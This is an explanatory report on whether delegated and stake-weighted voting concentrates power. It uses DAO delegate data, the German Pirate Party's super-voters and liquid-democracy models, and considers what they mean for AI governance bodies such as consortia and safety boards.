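# Delegated and weighted voting in AI governance bodies: does it concentrate power as it does in DAOs?

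## Delegated votes, weighted votes and how concentration is measured

In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), members vote with tokens under rules written into software on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. DAOs run lending services, exchanges and research funds, and the major ones together manage more than $8 billion, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes DAOs as promising to spread power among everyone with a stake in a project, whereas a company leaves decisions to a few executives. In practice, a few delegates, people who cast votes that others have passed to them, hold most of the votes. In half of the 52 DAOs examined in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), the largest delegate held about 42 percent or more of the delegated votes.

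Andrew Hall's *Liquid Democracy* (Hoover Institution, 2025) lists AI oversight, alongside blockchain projects and shareholder meetings, as a place for delegated voting, and counts vote concentration among the problems such voting has run into. AI bodies that adopted delegated or weighted votes might not concentrate power as DAOs do, because a DAO has several features that could each concentrate votes, and an AI body might copy only one of them. The AI bodies in question are developer consortia, standards bodies, safety boards and projects that issue their own tokens. Few of them use revocable delegation today, so there are few counted votes to study, and any assessment of them has to rely largely on their charters and on inference.

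### One vote, from holder to outcome

A governance token is a tradable digital asset that carries votes in a DAO. Uniswap, an exchange for digital assets that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain, has a token called UNI. Uniswap's developers first distributed UNI among the team, early investors and early users, and anyone can now buy it. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) compare UNI to a share that carries a vote at the shareholder meeting in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*.

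Someone who owns 1,000 UNI can't vote with them until they assign the votes to an address (an account on the blockchain). According to Uniswap's *Glossary*, this can be the holder's own address or that of someone they trust. A delegate chosen this way gains 1,000 votes, but the tokens stay in the holder's wallet, and the holder can still sell them or change delegates at any time.

A proposal in Uniswap is a piece of executable code, such as an instruction to pay a grant out of the treasury. Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, describes the steps for passing one. The proposer posts the idea on a forum for at least seven days, then runs a five-day poll outside the blockchain, in which it needs 10 million UNI in favor. To submit the binding version, the proposer needs 1 million UNI of delegated votes, so someone holding 1,000 UNI could not do it alone. After a two-day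 wait, delegates have seven days to vote. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and at least 40 million UNI support it. Two days later anyone can run the code, and the change takes effect without a manager's approval.

A holder can revoke a delegation in the middle of a vote, but the change affects only later proposals. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to a ready-made voting program for DAOs, describes how the software counts each delegate's weight as it stood when the proposal became active. Without this rule, a holder could vote, send the tokens to a second account and vote again.

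### Liquid delegation, stake-weighted voting and institutional seats

The Uniswap procedure lets token holders pass their votes to someone else, and it gives more votes to those who own more tokens. A body can have either feature without the other, or neither.

In liquid delegation, a voter passes their vote to another voter of their choice and can take it back at any time. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2020) points out that the broader term "liquid democracy" has no standard definition, but *Pirates in Wonderland* (2021) lists four properties that usually go with it: delegation is optional, voters can retract it, they can pick different delegates for different decisions, and delegates can pass on the votes they receive (transitivity). For example, if Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes.

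Delegation can give people unequal voting weight without any money being involved. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) takes as its model LiquidFeedback, decision-making software in which every participant starts with exactly one vote. A participant's weight is one plus the number of people whose delegations reach them, directly or through others. Anyone who votes on an issue themselves automatically suspends their own delegation for that issue. This gives ordinary members more control over their delegates than Uniswap holders have, because Uniswap holders must take back a delegation before the vote opens.

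In stake-weighted voting, a voter's weight grows with the money or tokens they hold or lock up. It doesn't require delegation. For example, a company's shareholders could all attend and vote their own shares. On a blockchain nobody checks identities, so one person can open any number of accounts, and under "one person, one vote" whoever opened the most would win. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that DAOs count coins instead because extra accounts then give no advantage. This reason doesn't apply to a body that knows its members by name. An AI consortium might still choose to give more votes to members who pay more, whereas a DAO open to anonymous strangers has few alternatives.

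An institutional seat is a place on a board that belongs to a named organization, country or person and carries a fixed vote. In the United Nations General Assembly, for example, each member state has one vote. It cannot buy more, and other states do not delegate theirs to it. DAOs have seats too. Madhwal and colleagues describe security councils and other small committees that exist alongside the token vote and can step in during an emergency.

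Voting systems often mix these features. Uniswap weights votes by stake and allows a limited form of delegation, in which delegates cannot pass votes on. A body could also sell its seats, which would let money buy influence even if each seat carried only a fixed vote.

Unequal holdings may not be the only cause of concentration in DAOs, so an AI body of equal voters could also see power concentrate if it adopted liquid delegation. In a simulation in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), where no voter has any wealth, almost all the votes end up with one delegate when voters can see whom others chose and delegates can pass votes on. Token ownership seems to make concentration worse, however. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which token-based organizations came out as more centralized than those that gave votes by share or by reputation.

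### Plutocracy and oligarchy

Critics often call DAOs plutocracies. In a plutocracy, wealth determines who has control, whereas oligarchy is rule by a few for any reason. A DAO can be both, but the evidence offered for plutocracy often shows only that a few people have control.

A delegate with 42 percent of the votes may own nearly all the tokens behind them, in which case control follows wealth. Or she may own almost none, and ten thousand small holders may have picked her because she reads the proposals and they don't. Her vote share is the same in both cases, but in the second her power would depend on other people's trust, which they could withdraw. Plutocracy without oligarchy is also possible, if tokens were spread evenly among fifty thousand rich people and everyone else were shut out.

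A list of vote shares can show that a few people hold the votes, but showing plutocracy also requires knowing whose tokens the delegates are voting. Fritsch and colleagues test for this by separating *single holder delegates*, who get at least half of their voting power from one holder, from *community delegates*, who don't. Where single holder delegates dominate, large owners are probably voting their own tokens, in many cases perhaps through a second address. The three DAOs they studied differed widely on this measure, so it would be hasty to call DAOs in general plutocracies.

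But the test can mislead, because a large owner may delegate votes to outsiders and leave them free to decide. The venture capital firm a16z has run a program for delegating its tokens, and Uniswap's treasury has done something similar. A proposal published on Goverland, a site for following DAO votes, would recall 12.5 million UNI of votes that the treasury lent out in 2022 and 2023, when few holders took part. Of these, 2.5 million went to the Uniswap Foundation and 10 million to a group of active delegates. A delegate who got most of their votes this way would count as a single holder delegate, although the votes did not come from their personal wealth.

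The German Pirate Party, which used liquid delegation for its internal votes, is a clear example of power becoming concentrated without anyone buying votes. Votes were free, yet the party still produced super-voters, delegates who had gathered far more votes than most others. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) repeats a report in *Der Spiegel* that the vote of one of them "was like a decree", though he held no party office. A ban on buying votes would not have limited his power, just as a right to withdraw delegations does not limit the power of an owner who has delegated to himself.

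### Four measures and one example

Suppose that five delegates hold all the delegated votes in an organization, with shares of 42, 20, 15, 12 and 11 percent.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Here the top-1 share is 42 percent and the top-3 share is 77 percent. These figures depend on whether shares are measured against delegated votes or all tokens. If holders have delegated only a fifth of all tokens, 42 percent of the delegated votes is 8.4 percent of all tokens.

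The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half the votes. A low number means high concentration. The largest delegate does not have a majority alone, but the top two have 62 percent, so the coefficient is 2. *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) credits Srinivasan and Lee with introducing the measure in 2017 and uses a threshold of 51 percent. Madhwal and colleagues count exactly half as enough, though the difference rarely changes the coefficient.

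The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = 0.42² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.12² + 0.11² = 0.1764 + 0.0400 + 0.0225 + 0.0144 + 0.0121 ≈ 0.265

The index runs from near 0, when votes are widely dispersed, to 1, when one holder has them all. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the biggest delegate has 42 percent of the votes but accounts for two thirds of the index. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal delegates that would be just as concentrated, which is about 3.8 for these five. Economists often multiply the index by 10,000, which gives 2,654 in this example. That is highly concentrated on the American antitrust scale quoted in *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), where the threshold is 2,500.

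*Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows that whenever one party holds a majority, the HHI must be above 0.25. An HHI of 0.25 or less therefore rules out a majority holder. A higher HHI does not prove that there is one, since the five delegates have an HHI above 0.25 and none of them holds a majority. None of these measures shows how often a delegate's choice changes the result. The Banzhaf index measures that, and it also depends on quorum rules.

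The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality in incomes, takes the average difference between all pairs of people, halves it and divides by the mean. With n holders ranked from smallest to largest, holder i having xᵢ votes, the formula is:

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

A coefficient of zero means perfect equality, and values close to 1 mean that one holder has nearly everything. For the five delegates, the numerator is −44 − 24 + 0 + 40 + 168 = 140, the denominator is 5 × 100 = 500, and the coefficient is 0.28. That would be a low figure for incomes in a country, which suggests that the Gini coefficient measures something other than who can control a vote.

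### Why the Gini coefficient misleads

Small accounts distort the Gini coefficient. In an example from Ovezik and colleagues, three holders with 3, 2 and 1 units have a coefficient of 0.22, and adding a fourth, empty account raises it to 0.42. Adding 995 empty accounts to the five delegates raises their coefficient from 0.28 to 0.996, though in neither case has anybody gained or lost a vote.

In *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* (2021), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that the coefficient combines two problems, that many people have very little and that a few people have a great deal. Both are serious in a country. But someone with $15 in a crypto wallet most likely opened it once for fun, so a thousand such wallets are not evidence that a few people hold too much power. Buterin recommends the HHI for measuring concentration and mentions the Nakamoto coefficient as a cruder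 alternative, because both depend almost entirely on the largest holdings.

The other difficulty is that one person can hold several accounts. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, by Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, shows that splitting holdings over several wallets can make a system look less equal than it is. If two people hold 10 units each and one of them splits the 10 into wallets of 9 and 1, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.3. The table applies both kinds of distortion to the five delegates, with real control identical in every row.

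| What the records show | Largest share | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five delegates, one account each | 42% | 0.265 | 2 | 0.28 |
| The same, plus 995 empty accounts | 42% | 0.265 | 2 | 0.996 |
| Largest delegate uses two accounts (41% and 1%) | 41% | 0.257 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Largest delegate uses three accounts (14% each) | 20% | 0.148 | 4 | 0.09 |

A better formula cannot solve this problem. Yaish and colleagues prove that no measure can both stay the same when someone splits a wallet and show a gain in equality when a richer person transfers wealth to a poorer one, and showing that gain is close to the whole point of measuring inequality. Splitting accounts also distorts the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient, as the last row shows, but in a known direction, since it always lowers the HHI and never lowers the Nakamoto coefficient. If split accounts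 are the only flaw in the data, true concentration is at least as high as the measured figure. An exchange that keeps thousands of customers' tokens in one account has the opposite effect, making ownership look more concentrated than it is.

The better remedy is to find out who owns each address or delegate record. When Ovezik and colleagues grouped Bitcoin addresses by known owner, the HHI of coin holdings rose. Madhwal and colleagues had no such information for delegates, so their figures describe delegate records rather than people. Bodies made up of institutional seats are easier to measure because the holder of each seat is named, although two of the named institutions may be subsidiaries of the same company.

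## How votes gather on a few delegates when everyone starts equal

In a hypothetical group, everyone has one vote and nobody can buy another. Dora joins first and votes on every proposal herself. Emil joins next and delegates to Dora. Fay also votes herself. Gus delegates to his friend Emil. Because Emil isn't voting, Gus's vote passes to Dora, who now casts three votes to Fay's one.

Hana joins last and wants to delegate too. If delegates couldn't pass votes on, she would have to choose Dora or Fay, the two who cast votes, and a random choice would be equally likely to pick either. With transitive delegation, she can choose any of the four members, and three of those choices would give Dora her vote. This happens even if nobody admires Dora or knows how many votes she has. Each person behind a delegate is one more way for the next vote to reach her, so large followings grow faster than small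 ones.

Visible popularity speeds this up. Suppose Hana can see how many people have chosen each member directly, and her chance of choosing a member is proportional to that number plus one. Dora and Emil have one delegation each, and Fay and Gus have none, so the weights are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Her vote now reaches Dora five times in six. If popularity sways her more strongly, so that her chances are proportional to the squares of these weights, her vote reaches Dora nine times in ten.

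Dora's vote count overstates her power somewhat, because she depends on the people in the middle of her chains. If Emil withdraws his delegation, Gus's vote leaves with his. Zhang and Grossi (2020) measure this dependence with a version of the Banzhaf index that also counts people who delegate. In their example, four members have one vote each and a proposal needs three votes to pass. When three members delegate directly to the fourth, the fourth is decisive in half of the possible combinations of other participants. When the four form a single chain, the person at the end still casts four votes, but that person and the two in the middle are each decisive in only a quarter of the combinations.

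Members can also break a chain by voting themselves. Grossi and colleagues suppose that each member relies on their delegate with probability p and otherwise votes directly. A chain of ℓ people then adds p + p² + … + p^ℓ expected votes to the person at its end. At p = 0.5, that sum stays below one vote however long the chain gets, while each direct delegation adds another half vote. They conclude that transitivity limits power once members can suspend their delegations. But this depends on members often voting directly. At p = 0.99, a chain of ten people adds about 9.5 votes, and members of the one large organization with good records seem to have been closer to this value of p.

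### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to poll its members on policy proposals. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyzes daily copies of its database from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations. Members could delegate all their votes, those in one policy area, or those on a single issue.

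Most users received no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The weights roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so voters with 100 votes were only about 24 times rarer than voters with 10. Concentration also grew over time. The Gini coefficient rose, although users without any delegations can inflate it. The network also shifted from circles of friends to ordinary members attached to a few super-voters, as mutual delegations became rarer and so did clusters in which a member's contacts were also connected to each other.

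Delegates voted more than other users. The median delegate voted on 64 issues, compared with 42 for people who had delegated at least once and 8 for users overall. There were 3,565 issues, so a typical delegator voted on just over 1 percent of them, although many weren't members for the whole period. Shared opinions explain the choice of delegate less than one might expect. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegate on 61 percent of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51 percent for two random members.

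The study doesn't show how much of the concentration came from delegation chains, from visible popularity, or from some people being more active and better known. Delegations on the platform were public, so all three could have contributed at once.

Kling and colleagues then measured how much power the super-voters had, counting a voter as having *potential power* in a vote if the voter's weight was large enough to decide it either way. Potential power grew roughly in proportion to weight and was greater than the standard Banzhaf and Shapley indices predicted. Those indices assume that a voter is as likely to reject a proposal as to approve it. The Pirates approved about 71 percent of proposals on average, and proposals typically needed two thirds, so many results fell close to that threshold, where a heavy voter can decide them.

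The super-voters used this power with moderate restraint. Removing all delegations from the count leaves 84.9 percent of results unchanged. When powerful delegates could decide a vote, about a third of the time they reversed the result the other voters would have reached, whereas random voting would have reversed about half. As members gained delegations, they also voted more often with the majority and approved more proposals. In a regression by Kling and colleagues, the chance of a yes vote rises from 69 percent for a voter with a weight of 1 to 76 percent for one with a weight of 100. The researchers suspect social pressure, since votes were public and a no from a delegate with a large weight could defeat a proposal by itself.

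This finding warrants caution because proposals needed a minimum number of supporters before they came to a vote, so agreeing with the majority usually just meant approving something popular. The curves relating behavior to weight also leave out the 38 voters with more than 100 delegations, who were the focus of the controversy, because there were too few of them for reliable statistics. Kling and colleagues write that there is no reason to assume the restraint is stable. It also didn't reassure members, many of whom stopped taking part after a debate about whether super-voters were compatible with democracy.

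### When each voter names two delegates

Paul Gölz and three co-authors modeled this process in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*. People join one at a time, as in the example of Dora and Hana. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. A newcomer who delegates names k earlier members, choosing each with probability proportional to (delegations that member has received + 1)^γ. When γ is 0, popularity doesn't affect the choice. Hana's choice in proportion to the weights 2, 2, 1 and 1 corresponds to γ = 1, and her choice in proportion to their squares corresponds to γ = 2.

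With one name per person and γ = 0, the expected weight of the first member is easy to follow. If t people have joined and S of them have votes that end up with the first member, the next person delegates with probability d and picks one of those S with probability S/t. So on average the weight grows by a factor of 1 + d/t at each step:

E[S(t+1)] = (1 + d/t) · E[S(t)]

Multiplying these factors gives approximately t^d / Γ(d+1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions and the denominator is close to 1. The expected maximum weight is at least this large, so it grows at least as fast as a power of the number of members, even though nobody in the model pays attention to popularity.

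In a variant of this process, each delegating newcomer names two people they would trust. The system follows both chains to the people who will actually vote and picks the one with less weight so far. With γ = 0, the maximum weight is then log₂(ln t) plus a constant, with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows. A heavy delegate can gain another vote only if both names lead to heavy delegates. If a tenth of all names do, both will once in a hundred times, and the chance shrinks further at each higher weight. Computer scientists use the same method to spread work over servers.

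The table applies the two formulas to groups of different sizes. Its last column leaves out the constant, so it shows how weights grow but doesn't give their actual values.

| Members | First member's expected votes, half delegate | First member's expected votes, nine in ten delegate | Two names: log₂(ln t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 (11%) | 66 (66%) | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 113 (1.1%) | 4,139 (41%) | 3.2 |
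| 1,000,000 | 1,128 (0.1%) | about 261,000 (26%) | 3.8 |

The system has to favor the delegate with less voting weight. If it picks between the two at random, the result at γ = 0 is exactly the same as with one name. A third or fourth name adds little. In simulations with 5,000 members, the benefit of two names remained nearly as large up to γ = 1, and some of it remained when only a fraction of the delegators gave a second name.

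Naming a second delegate stops helping at γ = 2. Popularity then matters so much that 99 percent of delegators name the same person twice, nearly always the delegate with the most votes, and one voter receives almost all the votes with or without the second name. Gölz and colleagues call values of γ this high unrealistic, which seems right for people who want two different delegates. Still, the result means that the remedy works only if people's second choices aren't all the same famous person.

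The team hasn't tested the model on real data, because the Pirate Party's data privacy officer couldn't share the party's records and the team knew of no other suitable data set. The model also assumes that people delegate only to members who joined before them, which rules out circular delegations. Its practical appeal is that it is voluntary. A limit on each delegate's weight would be simpler, but voters could get around it by copying their favorite delegate's ballot.

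### Whether concentration makes decisions worse

A super-voter who is usually right might be good for the group. Many supporters of liquid democracy hope that people who know little about an issue will pass their votes to people who know more. *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018), an earlier paper by three of the four researchers who developed the two-name model, examines this hope.

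In the paper's model, one of two options is correct, and each voter has a fixed probability of voting for it, called competence. The paper generously assumes that people delegate only to acquaintances more competent than themselves. It considers *local* rules, under which each voter decides by looking only at the people they know, such as "delegate to a random more competent acquaintance, if there is one". A good rule should meet two modest conditions. *Positive gain* requires that in some large groups the rule beats direct voting by at least a fixed amount. *Do no harm* requires that any loss relative to direct voting shrinks to zero as groups grow.

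Suppose everyone in a group knows one expert and nobody else. The expert is right with probability 4/5 and the others with probability 2/3. If all of them vote, their errors tend to cancel, and with 101 voters the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If all delegate to the expert, the group is right 80 percent of the time, however large it is. The group does worse even though every delegation goes to a more competent person, because it relies on one judgment instead of many independent ones.

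Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule, however clever, satisfies both conditions. A local rule that produces a gain must make voters delegate with positive probability in some situation, such as when they approve of k out of m acquaintances. One can then build a network in which a very large number of voters are in that situation and all approve of the same k people. Other voters, unconnected to them, make the contest close enough for these delegations to matter. Direct voting almost surely gets the right answer in this network, but with delegation the group fails whenever all k people are wrong at once, and the probability of that doesn't shrink as the group grows. The theorem doesn't apply if a central coordinator limits how many votes each delegate receives, because such a rule is no longer local.

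*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) strengthens the objection. Its example has one guru, a set of followers who can delegate only to the guru, and partisans whose votes are already certain. Depending on how the partisans split, the correct option may need nearly every follower's vote, in which case it has a real chance only if the followers delegate to the guru together. With a different split, it may need slightly fewer votes than the followers would cast for it on their own, and then direct voting almost surely succeeds. Followers can't see the partisans, so they must behave the same way in both cases. Any local rule therefore does badly in one of them, and its chance of a correct decision can fall almost 50 percentage points short of the better alternative. The proof doesn't use transitive delegation, so forbidding delegates to pass votes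 on would not remove the problem.

The same paper shows that a group can benefit considerably when some people delegate to voters who are *less* informed. It also shows that finding the best set of delegations is computationally hard, even for a coordinator who knows everyone's competence, so voters who act separately seem unlikely to find it.

### The reply, and what it assumes

These theorems say that bad cases exist. They don't say how common such cases are, and the networks in the proofs are rather contrived. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, drop the network altogether and let anyone delegate to anyone, on the grounds that people have often heard of experts they don't know personally. ("Fluid" is another word for liquid here.) They study three ways in which people might behave:

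- Everyone has the same probability of delegating and picks at random among those more competent than themselves.
- People delegate more often the less competent they are, but pick anybody at random.
- Everyone has the same probability of delegating and is somewhat more likely to pick a more competent person.

In the second and third cases, the largest weight grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters. In the first, it grows faster than that but more slowly than the group, so the largest share of the votes still tends to zero. In all three, delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by a fixed amount. These results are enough for delegation to satisfy probabilistic versions of both conditions. The later journal version, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2025), also quantifies how concentrated votes can become before accuracy falls.

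The first behavior is equivalent to the one-name model of Gölz and colleagues, with members joining in order of competence. Its growth looks alarming next to the almost flat curve that two names would give, which is the comparison Gölz and colleagues make. Halpern and colleagues only require the largest share to go to zero eventually, and it does. But that share can fall slowly, as the table shows. When nine in ten people delegate, the first member can expect about two thirds of the votes in a group of 100 and still has about a quarter in a group of a million. For a consortium with a hundred members, a guarantee about very large groups means little unless most members vote for themselves.

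Laboratory evidence suggests that people might not delegate in moderation. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) reports two experiments in which groups could delegate to experts who were better informed. A vote by everyone produced the most correct decisions, letting people abstain did nearly as well, and delegation came last. In the experiment for which the theory gave a precise optimum, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. A review of this work, *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), attributes the poor result to this over-delegation and suggests that liquid democracy may be less accurate than both direct and representative democracy. These were small groups playing a game, so the result shouldn't be generalized too far.

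Another important assumption is that voters err independently. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, consider news that arrives after people have delegated but before delegates vote, such as a security audit that may be accurate or misleading. Suppose a fifth of the members are specialists who are right 95 percent of the time after an accurate audit and 40 percent of the time after a misleading one, while the rest are right 60 percent of the time in either case. If both kinds of audit are equally likely, the specialists are right more often on average, at 67.5 percent. In a large group, direct voting would almost surely be right after either audit. If everyone delegates to the specialists for their higher average, the group will almost surely be wrong whenever the audit misleads. Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating by average competence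 can do lasting harm even when everyone can delegate to everyone, the setting that favored Halpern and colleagues. They suggest delegating only to people who are more competent whatever the news, though some groups may have few such people.

On balance, the accuracy debate shows that whether delegation among equals harms decisions depends on how many people delegate and how independently they choose their delegates. None of the three behaviors in the reply involves picking a delegate because others already have.

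### Hiding delegations until the vote closes

Zhuolun Li and Evangelos Pournaras test the effect of such copying in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, posted in July 2026 and revised that November. They propose encrypting delegations as people make them and revealing them all when votes are counted. They compare this *sealed* system with one where everyone can watch the delegations come in.

In the simulation with transitive delegation, 150 voters arrive one after another. Over 15 runs with visible choices, one delegate ended up with almost all the votes. With sealed choices, the effective number of delegates (1 divided by the HHI) was about ten, and the largest delegate held around 24 percent of the votes. This is a big improvement, but one person out of 150 still holds about 36 votes. Hiding popularity stops voters from copying each other, but votes still accumulate through chains of delegation.

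A second simulation removes the chains, so delegates can't pass votes on. It uses survey answers from 222 people who took part in a vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. The half with the lowest expertise scores delegate to the top tenth, and they tend to choose delegates close to them in age, neighborhood and political views. When earlier delegations are visible, the chance of choosing a delegate is also multiplied by (1 + delegations so far)^h, where h is the strength of herding and plays the same role as γ above. The largest delegate received 14 percent of the delegations when choices were sealed, 64 percent at h = 1.5 and 94 percent at h = 3. Under strong herding, the order in which people arrived affected who gained an early lead and which projects were funded in the simulation.

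Concentration also made the vote more vulnerable to absent delegates. When the 30 percent of delegates with the most delegations failed to vote, 30 percent of all ballots went uncounted in the sealed version and 51 percent at h = 1.5. A personal fallback ballot, which counts if all of a voter's delegates fail to vote, reduced the loss to about 3 percent in either version.

A single delegate ends up with practically all the votes only when h is well above 1, and nobody has measured h for delegations. Li and Pournaras borrow a range of 0 to 1.5 from other online networks. In a study they cite of 47 online social networks, 70 percent had a value below 1. The near-total concentration is therefore better read as a stress test than as a forecast. Good experimental evidence shows that visible popularity attracts more approval online, but experiments on liquid democracy haven't varied whether participants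 can see each other's delegations. The Aarau residents voted directly, so the delegations come from the model, which also assumes that people who don't vote today would use a delegate if they could.

Sealing has limits even if the model is right. Delegates can still campaign, and voters will still recognize well-known people. The system publishes all delegations after the count, so voters in the next round can see who was popular in the last one. It is therefore better suited to a body that collects fresh delegations for each decision than to one where they stay in place for years. A simpler measure, which needs no encryption, is to avoid sorting lists of delegates by the votes each already has. Hall recommends this in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* because such sorting encourages "clumping".

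## What delegation adds when votes are bought as tokens

Members of the Pirate Party all started with one vote, so the super-voters got their extra votes from members who delegated to them. Votes in a DAO are unequal before anyone delegates, because people can buy more of them. An AI governance body that adopted delegation without selling votes would avoid whatever part of the concentration in DAOs comes from ownership, but not the part that comes from delegation.

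### How concentrated delegated votes are now

The most recent figures come from Madhwal and colleagues, who collected their data on October 5, 2026 from Tally, a website where DAOs hold votes and token holders look for delegates. They started with all 7,864 organizations on the site and dropped test projects, duplicates, organizations that had never had a proposal, and tokens they couldn't match to a market price. That left 54 DAOs, 52 of which had usable delegate records. The shares in the table are shares of delegated votes, not of all tokens.

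| Measure | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share | 41.6% | 45.0% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Five largest delegates | 88.7% | 79.6% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Ten largest delegates | 97.8% | 88.3% | 39.3% | 100% |
| HHI | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 3.1 | 1 | 15 |

In at least half of these DAOs, one or two delegates hold a majority of the delegated votes, and ten hold nearly all of them. But concentration varies widely, and the sample isn't a cross-section of all DAOs, since every DAO in it has a traded token and holds binding votes on a blockchain. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous 12 months. In an inactive DAO, one person may hold all the delegated votes because nobody else has assigned any, so the medians may overstate concentration in active DAOs.

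Some large, active DAOs do look less concentrated than the median. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that in June 2025 it took 16 delegates to reach half of the delegated votes at Uniswap and 13 at Compound, a lending service. In March 2022, Fritsch and colleagues had counted 11 at Uniswap and 8 at Compound.

However, more valuable DAOs aren't reliably less concentrated. In Madhwal and colleagues' data, DAOs whose tokens have a higher total value also have more registered delegates, with a rank correlation of 0.55. But the correlation between value and the HHI is only −0.12, indistinguishable from zero. With 28 DAOs, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, having many registered delegates is weak evidence that votes are widely spread.

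### Who the largest voters are

In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues tried to find out who the largest voters were in four DAOs: Uniswap, the lending services Aave and MakerDAO, and Ampleforth, which issues a digital currency. They looked up each voter's pseudonym on governance forums, social media and the programming site GitHub, and followed transfers between accounts.

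Most of the 68 top voters in the data up to December 2022 were delegates. The researchers could not identify 25 of them, or 37 percent. The others were 14 individuals, 13 companies in the crypto sector, eight student blockchain societies, five venture capital or hedge funds, and three voters connected with the projects. In a second round of data, up to May 2023, the unidentified share was 46 percent.

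Born and colleagues take the large number of delegates as a sign that smaller holders pass their votes upward. They may be right, but they can't confirm it from their records because they often could not link a delegate to the holders behind the votes. An account that votes with another account's tokens counts as a delegate even if the same person owns both. Ampleforth's top voter was an individual who was also the ninth-largest token holder and had only two or three delegators, so delegation probably explains little of that person's position.

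The same paper reports the top voters' shares of both delegated votes and all tokens. At Ampleforth, holders had delegated 5 percent of the tokens in circulation. The top 20 voters controlled 96 percent of the delegated votes, or 4.8 percent of the tokens. At Uniswap, holders had delegated 27 percent, and the top 18 voters had 52 percent of the delegated votes, or about 14 percent of the tokens. The shares of delegated votes show who can decide a vote today, while the shares of all tokens show how easily other owners could outvote the current delegates if they assigned their votes.

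### Owners who delegate to themselves

In many DAOs, including Uniswap, token owners can't vote until they have delegated their votes, either to someone else or to themselves. A list of delegates therefore mixes people who represent others with owners who have only activated their own votes. If three people own 50, 30 and 20 tokens and each delegates to themselves, the records will show three delegates and an HHI of 0.38, though nobody has given a vote to anyone else.

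Self-delegation is very common. Calculations from the delegation records that Messias and Ide assembled show that 92 percent of delegations at Uniswap went from an account to itself, compared with 83 percent at Compound and 29 percent at ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain accounts readable names. But these percentages count accounts, and one large delegation can outweigh thousands of small ones.

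Measured in votes, however, Uniswap's largest voters got almost all their power from other accounts. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers Uniswap from September 2020 to April 2022 and follows the 84 accounts that ranked among the five largest voters in at least one vote. On an average day, these accounts together had about 40,000 votes that they had delegated to themselves and 128 million that other accounts had delegated to them.

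The figures seem to overstate how much of the power of Uniswap's leading voters came from others. The 84 accounts include one through which a16z, the venture capital firm, controlled up to 15 million votes that it owned. This is hundreds of times the total for self-delegation, so the researchers' method seems to have counted a16z's own votes as coming from others. That would happen whenever an owner kept tokens in one account and voted from another.

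Fritsch and colleagues provide a better indication for the same period by distinguishing single-holder delegates from community delegates. In March 2022, community delegates controlled less than 10 percent of the delegated votes at Uniswap and Compound, and about 60 percent at ENS. Most delegated votes at Uniswap and Compound thus belonged to delegates who depended on one large holder each, so concentration among delegates in these two DAOs seems mostly to reflect concentrated token ownership. Delegation itself accounted for more of the concentration at ENS.

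### Comparing direct and delegated votes

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to separate the two causes. The researchers chose 48 DAOs on Ethereum with the largest treasuries as of May 2024. Each had held a vote in the previous six months, and anybody could join by buying or earning tokens. They read the code of the voting programs to see what each one allowed, and took token data from the blockchain as of September 1, 2025. They also studied registration and staking, which both reduce the number of tokens that can vote.

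Token ownership already concentrated power in these DAOs. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Pahari and colleagues compared the combined share of the ten largest delegated voters with that of the ten largest direct voters. In about 20 percent of the DAOs, the delegated voters' share was more than five percentage points higher. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, it was 19.5 points higher. In about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible, which the researchers attribute to people rarely delegating.

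These numbers suggest that delegation usually adds modestly to the concentration that ownership has already produced. The paper's summary that delegation often centralizes voting power is fair for Gitcoin but rather strong for the whole sample.

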